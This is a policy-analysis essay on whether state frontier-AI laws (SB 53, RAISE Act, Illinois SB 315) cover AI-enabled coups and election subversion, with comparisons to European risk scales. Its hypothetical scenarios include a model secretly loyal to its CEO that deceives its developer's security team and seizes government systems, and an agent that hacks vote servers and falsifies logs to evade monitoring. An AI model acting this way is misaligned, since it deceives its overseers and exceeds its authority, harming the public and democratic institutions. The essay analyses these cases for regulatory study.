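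The risk of casualties was much greater than the actual toll. In May 1980, South Korean troops enforcing martial law killed well over 100 people in the city of Gwangju, so a developer could have foreseen that soldiers facing an angry crowd might shoot. Yoon's preparations were also dangerous. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years, reduced from 30, for ordering drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court called the plan highly reprehensible. Yoon's lawyers have said the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying trash. If North Korea had responded with artillery, the shelling could have crossed the casualty threshold in minutes, although a border clash before the decree and a shooting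 at the parliament would probably be separate incidents.

A developer that took those risks seriously would still have had no duty to assess them, because none of the conduct is on the list. Even if the model had drafted the decree, the list of politicians to arrest and the misleading press release that officials sent to foreign media, it would have done so for people who told it what to write. The exclusion for lawful government activity would be irrelevant, since it covers only the US federal government.

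If an American president did the same thing, that exclusion could matter a great deal. A developer has at most 15 days to decide whether to report a critical safety incident, and the Korean cases show that courts might take much longer to settle whether the exclusion applies. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the decree. The appeals court will rule on the insurrection charge more than two years after the decree, and Yoon still argues that declaring martial law is not an insurrection.

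### A secretly loyal model in government offices

The chief executive of an AI company has made its newest model secretly loyal to himself. Several government departments use the model to run payments, personnel files and official correspondence. On his signal, it locks senior officials out, issues instructions in their names and sends their decisions to his staff for approval. Nobody dies or is seriously injured, and replacing the compromised systems costs $40 million.

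The model has evaded the control of its users, the departments, so conduct (C) applies. No exclusion applies, but $40 million is only 4 percent of the dollar threshold, so the incident falls outside the definition even though one man now controls much of the government.

The state's best counterargument is that the model could steal money passing through the payment system. Controlling a $30 billion budget is probably not the same as taking it. But if the model sent $1.1 billion to companies that the chief executive owned, the state would have lost that money. The theft would meet the definition if the transfers counted as one incident. A model with access to the whole payment system could easily do this, so a developer that knew about the loyalty could hardly call the theft unforeseeable. But the company may not know about the loyalty, and the person who does know is giving the orders.

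Lawyers could also disagree about whether this is a single incident, especially if the model takes over the departments one at a time during a year.

It is less clear whether the company must report anything. Nobody was hurt, but the model must have deceived the company's security team to keep its loyalty hidden. That deception is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could reasonably say that a hidden loyalty inside a government's payment system meets that test. The company could answer that the model has obeyed one man but shown no sign that it would kill people or steal on a huge scale. It could also argue that the model did not deceive its developer, because it was acting on the chief executive's orders.

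A company run by the plotter is unlikely to report him, but other people can alert the state. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, although the office doesn't have to review the report. An official locked out of her own department could therefore file one. A large developer must also give its safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns about catastrophic risk or breaches of the act. The company must share these disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except an officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. That exception would help here if the employee can first connect the loyalty to a catastrophic risk or a breach.

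New York lets the public send in reports too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The list would help the state find out who controls the company, but the disclosure requirement doesn't make the company report whose orders the model follows.

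### An altered vote count

A campaign worker tells an AI agent to do whatever it takes to win the election for governor, then leaves it running for the weekend. The agent breaks into the servers that collect the county totals and moves enough votes to reverse the result. An audit later uncovers the change, and the state spends $200 million on a new election.

This is a cyberattack that nobody supervised, so it is conduct (B). It is plausibly a single incident, because the agent changed one set of results in one operation. But the harm is too small to meet either threshold. There were no casualties, and even if the whole $200 million cost of the new election counts as a loss of property, it is a fifth of the dollar threshold.

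A developer assessing this risk couldn't assume that the agent would stop at one state. At $200 million each, new elections in five states would cost exactly $1 billion, so it would take six to exceed that amount. Six separate break-ins would probably count as six incidents. But if all six states bought their counting software from one company and the agent broke into that company once, the state enforcing the law would have a good argument that there was a single incident. The developer's duty to assess election hacking could therefore depend on how many states use the same supplier.

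Many of the developer's other assessments would still be useful here. An agent that can break into election servers can probably also attack banks or hospitals, and a large developer has to manage those risks if they are foreseeable and material. A safeguard that stops a model from breaking into a bank should often stop it from breaking into an election office. This protection would fail if the election office had hired the agent to process the results and given it valid access. The agent could then falsify the count without breaking in, and a test of its hacking skills might reveal nothing about whether it would do so.

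The developer would probably have nothing to report after the election. California's emergency office already considers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to be below the reporting threshold, and that attack was also autonomous and apparently injured no one. If the agent had also falsified its logs to get past the developer's monitoring, the state could argue that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the agent might hide an attack on a hospital the same way.

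### A coup planned with a model

Several colonels spend three months planning a coup with a commercial AI model. It advises them on which units to move, which roads to block and what to announce on television. People make every decision and carry out every step. On the night of the coup, 80 people die in fighting around the presidential palace.

The death toll is well above the threshold, and the fighting is a single incident. But the coup falls outside the definition because the model did nothing on the list. It gave expert help with conventional weapons and troop movements, which (A) doesn't cover, and it remained under human direction throughout. The exclusion for public information might cover some of the model's general advice, but probably not a detailed plan for this army.

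A lawyer for the state could argue from the grammar of the definition that the words about a single incident and the listed conduct limit only the property loss. The 80 deaths would then be enough, whatever the model did. This is the weaker reading, but only in this case, of the six, would it decide the result without any dispute about the casualties.

The facts of the planning could also be less clear than in the colonels' account. If the model chose targets on the night and an officer approved hundreds of them without reading the details, the state could argue that nobody meaningfully supervised the killings, which would move the case into (B).

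Whether the developer must report the coup depends on how the colonels got the model. If they paid for a subscription, the developer has nothing to report, even if its logs contain the whole plan. If they stole the model's weights, the theft is a critical safety incident once it results in a death or bodily injury. The developer would then have to report it whether or not the model did anything on the list. The developer could still object that the theft didn't cause the deaths, because the colonels could have planned the same coup with another company's model.

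Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer that discovers the plan a week in advance to warn anyone. The 24-hour emergency rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and even the theft of the weights counts as one only if it leads to an injury. A responsible company would presumably call the authorities anyway.

### A power grid disabled during a coup

Another group of plotters tells a model to keep the government from communicating for one night and lets the model choose the method. Without further human involvement, the model breaks into the control systems of a regional power grid and destroys several large transformers, causing a property loss of $1.5 billion. The plotters take power before morning, and nobody dies.

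This incident meets the whole definition. The loss is above $1 billion and arises from one cyberattack that nobody meaningfully supervised. No exclusion applies, because the plotters were not carrying out lawful activity of the federal government.

The coup doesn't affect this result. The same damage would qualify if a criminal gang had used the model to cause it and demanded a ransom, and no harm would qualify if the plotters had taken power without attacking the grid. The amount of harm under the statute is also the same whether the new regime collapses the next day or rules for 30 years.

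In a real case, the developer's lawyers would look closely at the $1.5 billion estimate. Estimates of the cost of a blackout often combine ruined equipment and spoiled food with lost business, which is probably not property. If $500 million of the estimate were lost business, the remaining damage would be exactly $1 billion, and the incident would fall outside the definition. The lawyers could also argue that somebody supervised the attack. If one of the plotters watched it on a screen and could have stopped it, conduct (B) might not apply, even though the damage would be the same.

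Before deploying the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could attack a power grid on its own. The developer would also have had to apply its planned mitigations and summarise the assessment in its transparency report. It could have redacted details to protect public safety or national security, as long as it described what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as those concerns allowed. It would not have had to assess whether anyone might use a blackout to overthrow a government.

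The attack is also a critical safety incident, so the usual reporting deadlines apply. If hospitals are still without power and patients could die, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be difficult during a coup, because the police or the ministry that would normally receive the warning could be helping the plotters. The acts let the developer notify any authority appropriate to the incident, but give no guidance for cases where two groups claim to be the government.

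Each state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could answer all four accurately by describing the attack on the grid, without mentioning the coup.

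## Why the legislatures settled on deaths, property and listed conduct

The definition reached its present form in stages between 2024 and 2026. California's first attempt was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Both houses passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both used the term "critical harm" for what the present laws call "catastrophic risk". Illinois adopted California's definition in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

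| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Which events count together | Conduct that counts | Clause on comparable harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million of damage | No single-incident rule | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight | Yes |
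| RAISE Act, first version, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | No single-incident rule | The same weapons; crimes with limited human intervention | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | Expert help with the same weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; theft, extortion, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention; evading control | No |
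| SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident | Expert help with the same weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful supervision; evading control | No |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | As in enacted SB 53 | As in enacted SB 53 | As in enacted SB 53 | As in enacted SB 53 | No |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | As in enacted SB 53 | As in enacted SB 53 | As in enacted SB 53 | As in enacted SB 53 | No |

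Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's harm threshold, its three kinds of listed conduct and its exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and other software. Illinois departed from California in other provisions, such as the requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance. But the audit covers a framework about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has no duty to ask about coups either.

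### What each change did to the definition

The most visible change to SB 53 was the drop in its casualty threshold from 100 in the July 2025 text to 50 in the enacted law, which widened the definition. A coup with 80 deaths would meet the enacted threshold but not the earlier one. The enacted threshold is also easier to reach than the RAISE Act's 100, although Gluck describes it as "higher".

Most of California's other changes that summer narrowed the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, sets out a version that let harm accumulate over a "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text covers only "a single incident". A leader who replaced the election commission in March and had protesters shot in November might have fallen within the July wording.

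The list of conduct shrank too. In July it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whether or not a person directed it. Now, if officers used a model to help them shut down a country's banks and telephone network, their close supervision would take the attack outside the definition. The July list also included any serious or violent felony committed with limited human intervention, and in California those felonies include kidnapping. The enacted list names murder and assault instead, which leaves out kidnapping but widens the list slightly by including simple assault, which is not a serious felony.

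The required degree of autonomy rose from "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a drone operator approves targets in batches of 100, that could easily count as limited intervention under the old wording, but under the new wording a prosecutor would have to argue that the operator's approval was meaningless. The change to the property wording is harder to classify, because dropping "rights in money" probably narrowed the definition, while adding "loss of" property widened it or at least made it clearer. The exclusion for share prices, added at the same time, narrowed it.

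California also narrowed the duty to report. The July text required a developer to report any model that deceived it in order to subvert the developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke this, even if the deception did not demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk. So a company that discovered a secret loyalty in a model used by government departments would probably have had to report it.

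New York's amendments had more mixed effects. The original RAISE Act had no single-incident rule, and it counted any crime in the state's Penal Law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That would have included coercion, the offence that best describes frightening an official into certifying a false result. The amended act counts only the crimes on California's list and adds California's exclusions. But it also halves the casualty threshold, covers models that evade control, and drops a demanding rule about harm inflicted by other people.

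That rule changed during the original bill's passage. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill held a developer responsible for harm by an "intervening human actor" if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. According to Gluck's summary, the version that passed held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable steps could have prevented it. Nearly every coup involves intervening human actors, and few developers could expect a coup as a probable consequence of releasing a model.

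Most of these changes affect only takeovers that cause casualties or property loss. A self-coup that causes neither falls outside every version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the table, because each version requires one or the other. SB 1047 is the only text that might have covered it.

### SB 1047's clause on harms of comparable severity

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined four kinds of critical harm. The first was mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The third was harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct caused death, great bodily injury, or property damage or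 loss and would be a crime under the Penal Code if committed by a human. The fourth was "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the first three.

The bill set a lower dollar threshold than SB 53, $500 million, and would have adjusted it for inflation. The threshold was also potentially broader, because it referred to "damage" without expressly limiting it to property. If an attack on a power grid destroyed $50 million of equipment and cost businesses $600 million in lost trade, the state could have argued that the whole $650 million counted. Most of that sum probably wouldn't count under SB 53.

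An earlier draft of the bill already had a version of the fourth part, "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, has nearly the final wording. Legislators had months to remove the clause, and both houses passed the bill with it.

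The clause covered harm that a model had "caused or materially enabled". It did not require the model to act alone, cause a single incident or commit a particular crime. It would very likely have covered the colonels who plan a coup with a commercial model and kill 80 people, since 80 deaths are a grave harm to public safety on any reading and it would not have mattered that humans directed the model.

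A bloodless self-coup is a harder case. The state could have argued that "security" must add something to "safety", and that people are not secure when a ruler can jail them and no court can stop him. A developer would have answered that courts read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and that because those items all involved mass casualties or very large damage, a harm of comparable severity should involve something similar. I expect a court would have accepted the developer's argument for a falsified vote count that led to no arrests or violence. Mass detention of political opponents would have been a closer question.

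Even if a court had read the clause generously, it might have had little to enforce. SB 1047's penalties applied if a model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, according to *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on September 11. A developer that ignored the risk of a quiet takeover could have broken the law without being liable for a penalty.

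The clause was gone from SB 53 by July 2025, and neither committee analysis of that bill explains its removal. The long passage of Newsom's veto message that the committee reproduced does not mention the clause. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

Vagueness is the obvious explanation for why SB 53 dropped the open-ended fourth part of SB 1047's definition of critical harm, but it would have been a better reason in 2024. SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company unsure what the fourth part covered might have been unsure whether it could sell its product. SB 53 has no such prohibition. A company that misjudged an open-ended clause in SB 53 would risk a penalty for an inadequate document, which is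 a much smaller problem.

### The Assembly committee's discussion of democracy

The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses political dangers at some length. It describes deepfakes already used to try to influence elections, research that found chatbots more persuasive than humans, and a secret experiment on Reddit users in which researchers had chatbots pose as real people. One bot claimed to be a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. The committee warned that such exploitation at scale "could undermine democratic institutions".

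The committee's discussion of systemic risks comes closer to the subject of coups. A few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, and the committee quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on the possible consequences. He writes that those in control of powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent, spread propaganda and disinformation". The committee adds that the possible implications for democracy and human rights, among other things, are profound.

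Two pages later, the committee set out the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers none of this, and did not comment on the difference. The survey of risks looks like general background that the committee's staff carried from one hearing to the next, so the analysis doesn't support the conclusion that legislators considered the threat to democracy and rejected it. The survey also mentions biased algorithms, lost jobs, privacy violations and copyright infringement, which the definition doesn't cover either. The passage on democratic institutions was already in the July analysis, when the list of dangerous capabilities was longer but still had nothing on elections or government.

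California judges often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and a developer could point out that legislators had read about the suppression of dissent and then voted for a definition that omitted it. That would make it harder for the attorney general to argue that legislators meant "serious injury" or "intangible property" to include the loss of lawful government.

### How much is known about the legislators' reasons

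The committee did give a reason for including the listed conduct. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models, and they recommended concentrating on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines posed. The committee wrote that each item on the list is a capability that would previously have required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could explain how to make a new one. The committee also argued that models, unlike earlier technologies, can commit crimes, deceive users or evade control with little human prompting.

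This only partly explains the list. Nobody needs expert knowledge to commit an assault, so only the reference to autonomy can justify listing it. The same reasoning could also support adding takeovers to the list. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials that plotters have always needed. If they are right, the marginal risk is large, because search engines can't replace those people.

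The committee was more direct about the September amendments. It wrote that the bill had been "narrowed in several significant ways" to address opposition concerns, and listed the tighter definitions and new exclusions among the examples. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, repeats the list. This is good evidence that opposition shaped the definition, but there is no comparable evidence about who asked for which words, or that anyone wanted to exclude coups.

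Both analyses quote much of a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The three groups complained that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models, endangered trade secrets, and imposed $1 million fines for what might be paperwork errors. The "brightline threshold" they requested was for deciding when whistleblowers could report a danger. None of the quoted passages mentions elections, coups or the phrase "course of conduct". A reasonable guess is that company lawyers disliked that phrase because it could let years of unrelated misuse count as one catastrophe.

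New York and Illinois probably valued having the same rule as California. A shared definition lets a company carry out one assessment for three states. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, which makes their laws a de facto national standard. Illinois had the 50-person wording by May 19, 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws therefore share the gap in California's drafting, whether or not legislators in those states considered it.

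### Numbers that people can count

A good argument for the harm threshold is that people can usually agree on how many people died, but may never agree on whether a president who ignores a court order has damaged constitutional government or defended it. A legislature that attaches penalties to a definition owes companies fair warning of what the definition covers, and casualties and dollars give clearer warning than a phrase such as "serious harm to democracy".

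The advantage is smaller than it seems, because the main duties apply before anyone has died, when a developer has no victims to count and must judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material. Even after an event, official figures can differ widely, as they do for the Capitol attack. The legislatures therefore accepted a lot of uncertainty about the harms they chose to cover.

The legislatures also listed conduct that is hard to measure, such as "evading control". Engineers can disagree about whether a model that ignored an instruction was evading control or malfunctioning. Legislators apparently thought the danger serious enough to justify an imprecise term, backed by a numerical threshold. The main obstacle to treating takeovers the same way is that the threshold would exclude most of them.

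### Agreement about the listed dangers

SB 53 passed in committee 10–0 and then in the Senate 37–0. Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", and said the bill would formalise what it and other companies already did. Limiting the definition to familiar dangers made that support easier to get. Adding the seizure of power might have started an argument about which politicians the sponsors had in mind.

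That political problem is real, because a Californian statute about coups would be drawn into the unresolved dispute among American judges, prosecutors and presidents over how to treat the people who attacked the Capitol. But the legislature included loss of control on the list even though experts disagreed about it. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged "considerable disagreement" about how much risk rogue or deceptive AI poses, and attributed this partly to a small though growing body of evidence.

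It was sensible to ask for evidence, since Newsom had written in his veto message that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In 2025 nobody could point to a coup carried out with a frontier model or a pandemic caused by one. The historical evidence on takeovers is stronger, because hundreds of coups have happened and scholars have studied how they succeed. The claim that AI would make takeovers easier was weaker, because at that time it rested mainly on scenarios and theoretical argument.

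A legislator could reasonably have wanted stronger evidence before acting, but the committee also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could leave society unprepared or even make the risk impossible to reduce. This warning applies especially to a successful coup, because the legislature may no longer be able to change the law afterward.

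### The burden on developers and the state

A shorter list of covered risks costs developers less to comply with. Developers already have methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a network, but no equally established test of whether it can help a general take over a capital. A rushed requirement to assess that risk might produce only vague assurances. A longer list would also cost regulators more. The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might already need a few million dollars a year to receive risk summaries and review incident reports.

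Covering one more danger would still cost companies with more than $500 million in revenue only a modest amount. SB 53 prescribes no specific test and lets each developer set its own capability thresholds. For secret loyalties, much of the work would overlap with checks a careful company already makes, such as recording who can change a model's training data and testing whether the model deceives its overseers. A developer with no good test for part of the risk could say so in its framework, which would at least tell the public where the science is weak.

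The burden on developers is a better argument against covering every kind of political harm than against covering only coups, self-coups and election subversion. If the definition included any use of AI that might reduce trust in government, a developer would have to assess millions of ordinary conversations. A duty limited to those three threats would be far smaller.

### Political speech

A high threshold for physical harm also keeps the state out of arguments about what people may say. A reader's comment on the *Guide to SB 1047*, posted on the forum LessWrong, imagines Governor Newsom demanding that the attorney general shut down Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because it threatens democracy. The attorney general replies that the bill covers only catastrophic harm, "not mean posts on X". The commenter meant this as reassurance, but he listed only weapons of mass destruction, mass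 casualties and $500 million of damage, and left out the bill's clause on comparable harms. A governor looking for an excuse to shut down Grok would have started with that clause.

Recent cases support the concern. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated content about elections, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. A month earlier, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court had found a constitutional problem even with a reporting requirement, under which social media companies had to tell California how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A version of SB 53 that required developers to publish their policies on political propaganda could have faced the same challenge.

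But much of what makes a takeover possible is conduct rather than speech, such as an AI agent changing the vote totals on a county's server or a robot blocking the door of a parliament. A legislature could cover those acts without covering campaign messages. The line would be hard to draw in some cases, for example if a model impersonated an election official to send voters to the wrong place. Still, the list already includes theft by false pretenses and extortion, which people usually commit with words, and the legislatures evidently did not think that including them threatened free speech.

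### Existing criminal law

Someone could also argue that SB 53 needs no provision on coups because they are already illegal. Federal law punishes seditious conspiracy with up to 20 years in prison and makes it a crime to knowingly cast or count false ballots in a federal election. California and New York also have their own laws against election crimes.

The fact that a coup is already a crime doesn't explain why the legislatures left it out, since they included murder, theft and biological weapons, which are also crimes. Criminal law punishes the person who commits the act and anyone who knowingly helps. A developer that sells a general-purpose model without wanting to assist a coup will normally not be guilty of a crime, however careless it has been. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on that developer while it can still reduce the risk.

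Criminal law is also weaker against coups than against other crimes, because a plotter who succeeds may choose the next attorney general. Even when an attack fails, a later change of government can undo the prosecutions. President Trump returned to office by winning an election and pardoned nearly everyone charged over the Capitol attack. A duty that applies before a model's release does not depend on who later holds power.

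A related objection is that protecting the constitutional order is the federal government's job. Newsom rejected a similar argument in his veto of SB 1047, writing that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. The objection is also weak in the case of a self-coup by a president, because the federal government would then be the source of the danger.

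### What developers cover voluntarily

SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow companies to address risks outside the statutory definition, and some have. These companies make their broader commitments mostly in documents about how a model should behave, and much less in the safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and safeguards.

Anthropic went furthest in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control. It gives unconstitutional seizures of power and election fraud as examples of illegitimate conduct, and compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts in the past. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it.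 Those could include models built for government customers, which might matter most in a coup.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say the company won't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or persecution, or to erode participation in civic processes. These bans cover several methods a new regime would need, but they address the seizure of power itself less explicitly. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bars users from making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes in order to deceive. It regulates the customer's conduct and says little about what a model should do if a head of state gives it an unlawful order.

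The safety frameworks offer less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for political takeover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI then left to its other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale. That threshold could help against one kind of election interference, but not against a loyal robot army or a secretly loyal payment system.

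SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks and explain changes to them, but these duties do not cover a separate document about model behaviour. If Anthropic deleted the passage on seizures of power from Claude's constitution, it would not have to explain the change to California, although customers and journalists would notice.

Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains the best argument against relying on such promises. Anthropic warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure work even as their models became more powerful. The same incentives apply to promises about political power, perhaps more strongly, since a government that wants an obedient model may also be a very large customer.

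Written rules for a model are also least reliable against the people who train it. A rule against helping with coups can stop an outsider who asks for a plan, unless the outsider tricks the model into ignoring it. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could have engineers train a version without the rule and leave the published rules unchanged.

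## How harm to constitutional government can be measured

A threshold for the loss of lawful and accountable government would have to be about as easy to use as a count of deaths or dollars. A developer needs to be able to apply it before releasing a model, and an outsider, such as a state attorney general, needs to be able to check the result. It should not count ordinary politics, such as a bitter election or an unpopular law, as a catastrophe. It should also work within days of an event, because both states set deadlines of 15 days or less for reporting incidents.

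### National scales that rank democracy beside deaths

European civil protection agencies face a similar problem when they compare floods and pandemics with threats to the state. The Netherlands grades every kind of damage from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), and damage to the democratic order has its own criterion alongside deaths and costs. The rules are in Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a guide by a network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services, which names a coup as one possible cause of such damage. Analysts look at five indicators:

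- the work of elected representatives;
- the work of public administration;
- the system of public order and security;
- the independence of the courts;
- constitutional and legal rights, including the right to vote.

For each indicator, assessors decide whether the impairment is absent, limited or considerable. Only a structural impairment counts, so a single disrupted sitting of parliament would not. Under the guide, an impairment is considerable if it affects a large share of elected representatives, or if people in a substantial area can no longer exercise their rights in practice. The final grade depends on how many indicators the event affects and how badly.

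| Severity | 1 or 2 indicators affected | 3 or 4 affected | All 5 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment is considerable | A | B | C |
| Fewer than half are considerable | Cannot occur | C | D |
| At least half are considerable | C | D | E |

The grade then rises by one step if all the impairments are limited but last more than half a year. It changes to E if exactly four indicators are affected and all four impairments are considerable.

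Suppose a president closes the legislature, replaces most of the judges and bans opposition newspapers. That is considerable impairment on three indicators, which gives a D. If he also corrupts the police at every level, the grade becomes E, even if nobody has died. The guide also counts "undermining" whose effects appear only later, so a secretly loyal model installed in government offices could receive a grade before anyone activates it.

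Norway uses a shorter list and more arithmetic. DSB's *Method and process risk analysis at societal level* sets out how the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection scores imagined disasters. Experts rate how far an event has each of four characteristics:

- it threatens the ability of parliament and the government to function;
- it threatens key institutions, such as the central administration, courts, financial sector and media;
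- people perceive it as an attack on key values, such as democracy and freedom of expression;
- people perceive it as an attack on the individual's basic security and integrity.

Each of the four ratings runs from 0 (not present) to 3 (present to a great extent), and their average determines the grade. An average below 1 gets no grade. The table below adds the equivalent total out of 12 and shows the scale alongside Norway's scales for physical harm.

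| Grade | Average for democratic values and capacity to govern | Points out of 12 | Deaths | Serious injuries or illnesses | Direct financial loss, in Norwegian kroner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0–1.3 | 4–5 | 1–5 | 1–20 | Under 100 million |
| B | 1.4–1.7 | 6 | 6–20 | 21–100 | 100–500 million |
| C | 1.8–2.1 | 7–8 | 21–100 | 101–300 | 0.5–2 billion |
| D | 2.2–2.5 | 9–10 | 101–300 | 301–1,200 | 2–10 billion |
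| E | 2.6–3.0 | 11–12 | Over 300 | Over 1,200 | Over 10 billion |

The harm thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are uneven when rated on the Norwegian scale. Fifty-one deaths rate a C, 51 serious injuries rate a less severe B, and $1 billion of property damage (roughly 10 billion kroner) falls on the border between D and E. A legislature that wanted to cover political harm as grave as 51 deaths could set its threshold at a C, which requires seven of 12 points.

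The matching letters are a convention, and nobody has shown that seven points of damage to democracy is as bad as 51 deaths. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid guide acknowledges that its criteria for social and political stability are meant to predict consequences for society, not to provide measurable units as its criteria for deaths and costs do. But a statute that treats 51 deaths and $1 billion as equivalent also relies on a convention, and neither state has explained how it chose those figures.

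DSB is also more precise than the two state laws about some physical harms. It defines a serious injury as one that needs hospital treatment or may cause prolonged impairment, and it includes post-traumatic stress in its definition of serious illness. It also allows analysts to count permanent falls in share values as indirect losses, whereas both state laws exclude them.

*Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (2025), from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, assigns a monetary value to each of 12 kinds of damage. It values a death at 7.4 million francs and a day on which one person suffers a disruption of public order or security at 500 francs. If soldiers confined all nine million residents to their homes for a day, the total would be 4.5 billion francs, several times the $1 billion threshold, even if they damaged no property.

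The Swiss method also assigns a monetary value to a loss of public confidence in the government. Its eight classes range from a few days of highly critical press coverage, valued at 27 million francs, to a lasting or irreversible loss of confidence in which local groups begin to organise public life themselves, valued at 87 billion francs.

These prices make different disasters easy to compare, but Switzerland's 12 indicators measure the disorder around a seizure of power better than the seizure itself, because none of them records whether the constitution is still in force. A pandemic lockdown could produce the same figure as a junta's curfew. A popular leader could abolish the courts without losing much public confidence, while a lawful government that raised the pension age might face weeks of strikes and score badly.

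### South Korea's martial law decree on the Norwegian scale

The South Korean decree of December 2024 is a useful case to score, because it caused no known deaths and its largest measurable loss was in share prices. President Yoon's proclamation banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and placed the media under military control. These are reasonable scores for what happened that night:

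| Characteristic | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to parliament and government | 3 | Soldiers entered the parliament while its members were trying to vote |
| Threat to key institutions | 2 | The military claimed control of the media, but the courts and ministries kept working |
| Attack on key values | 3 | The proclamation suspended political freedom across the country |
| Attack on individual security and integrity | 2 | Soldiers confronted civilians, and officials had a list of politicians to arrest |

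The scores total 10 points and average 2.5, which is a D. The decree gets the same grade as an accident that kills between 101 and 300 people, although the decree gets no grade on Norway's scale for deaths.

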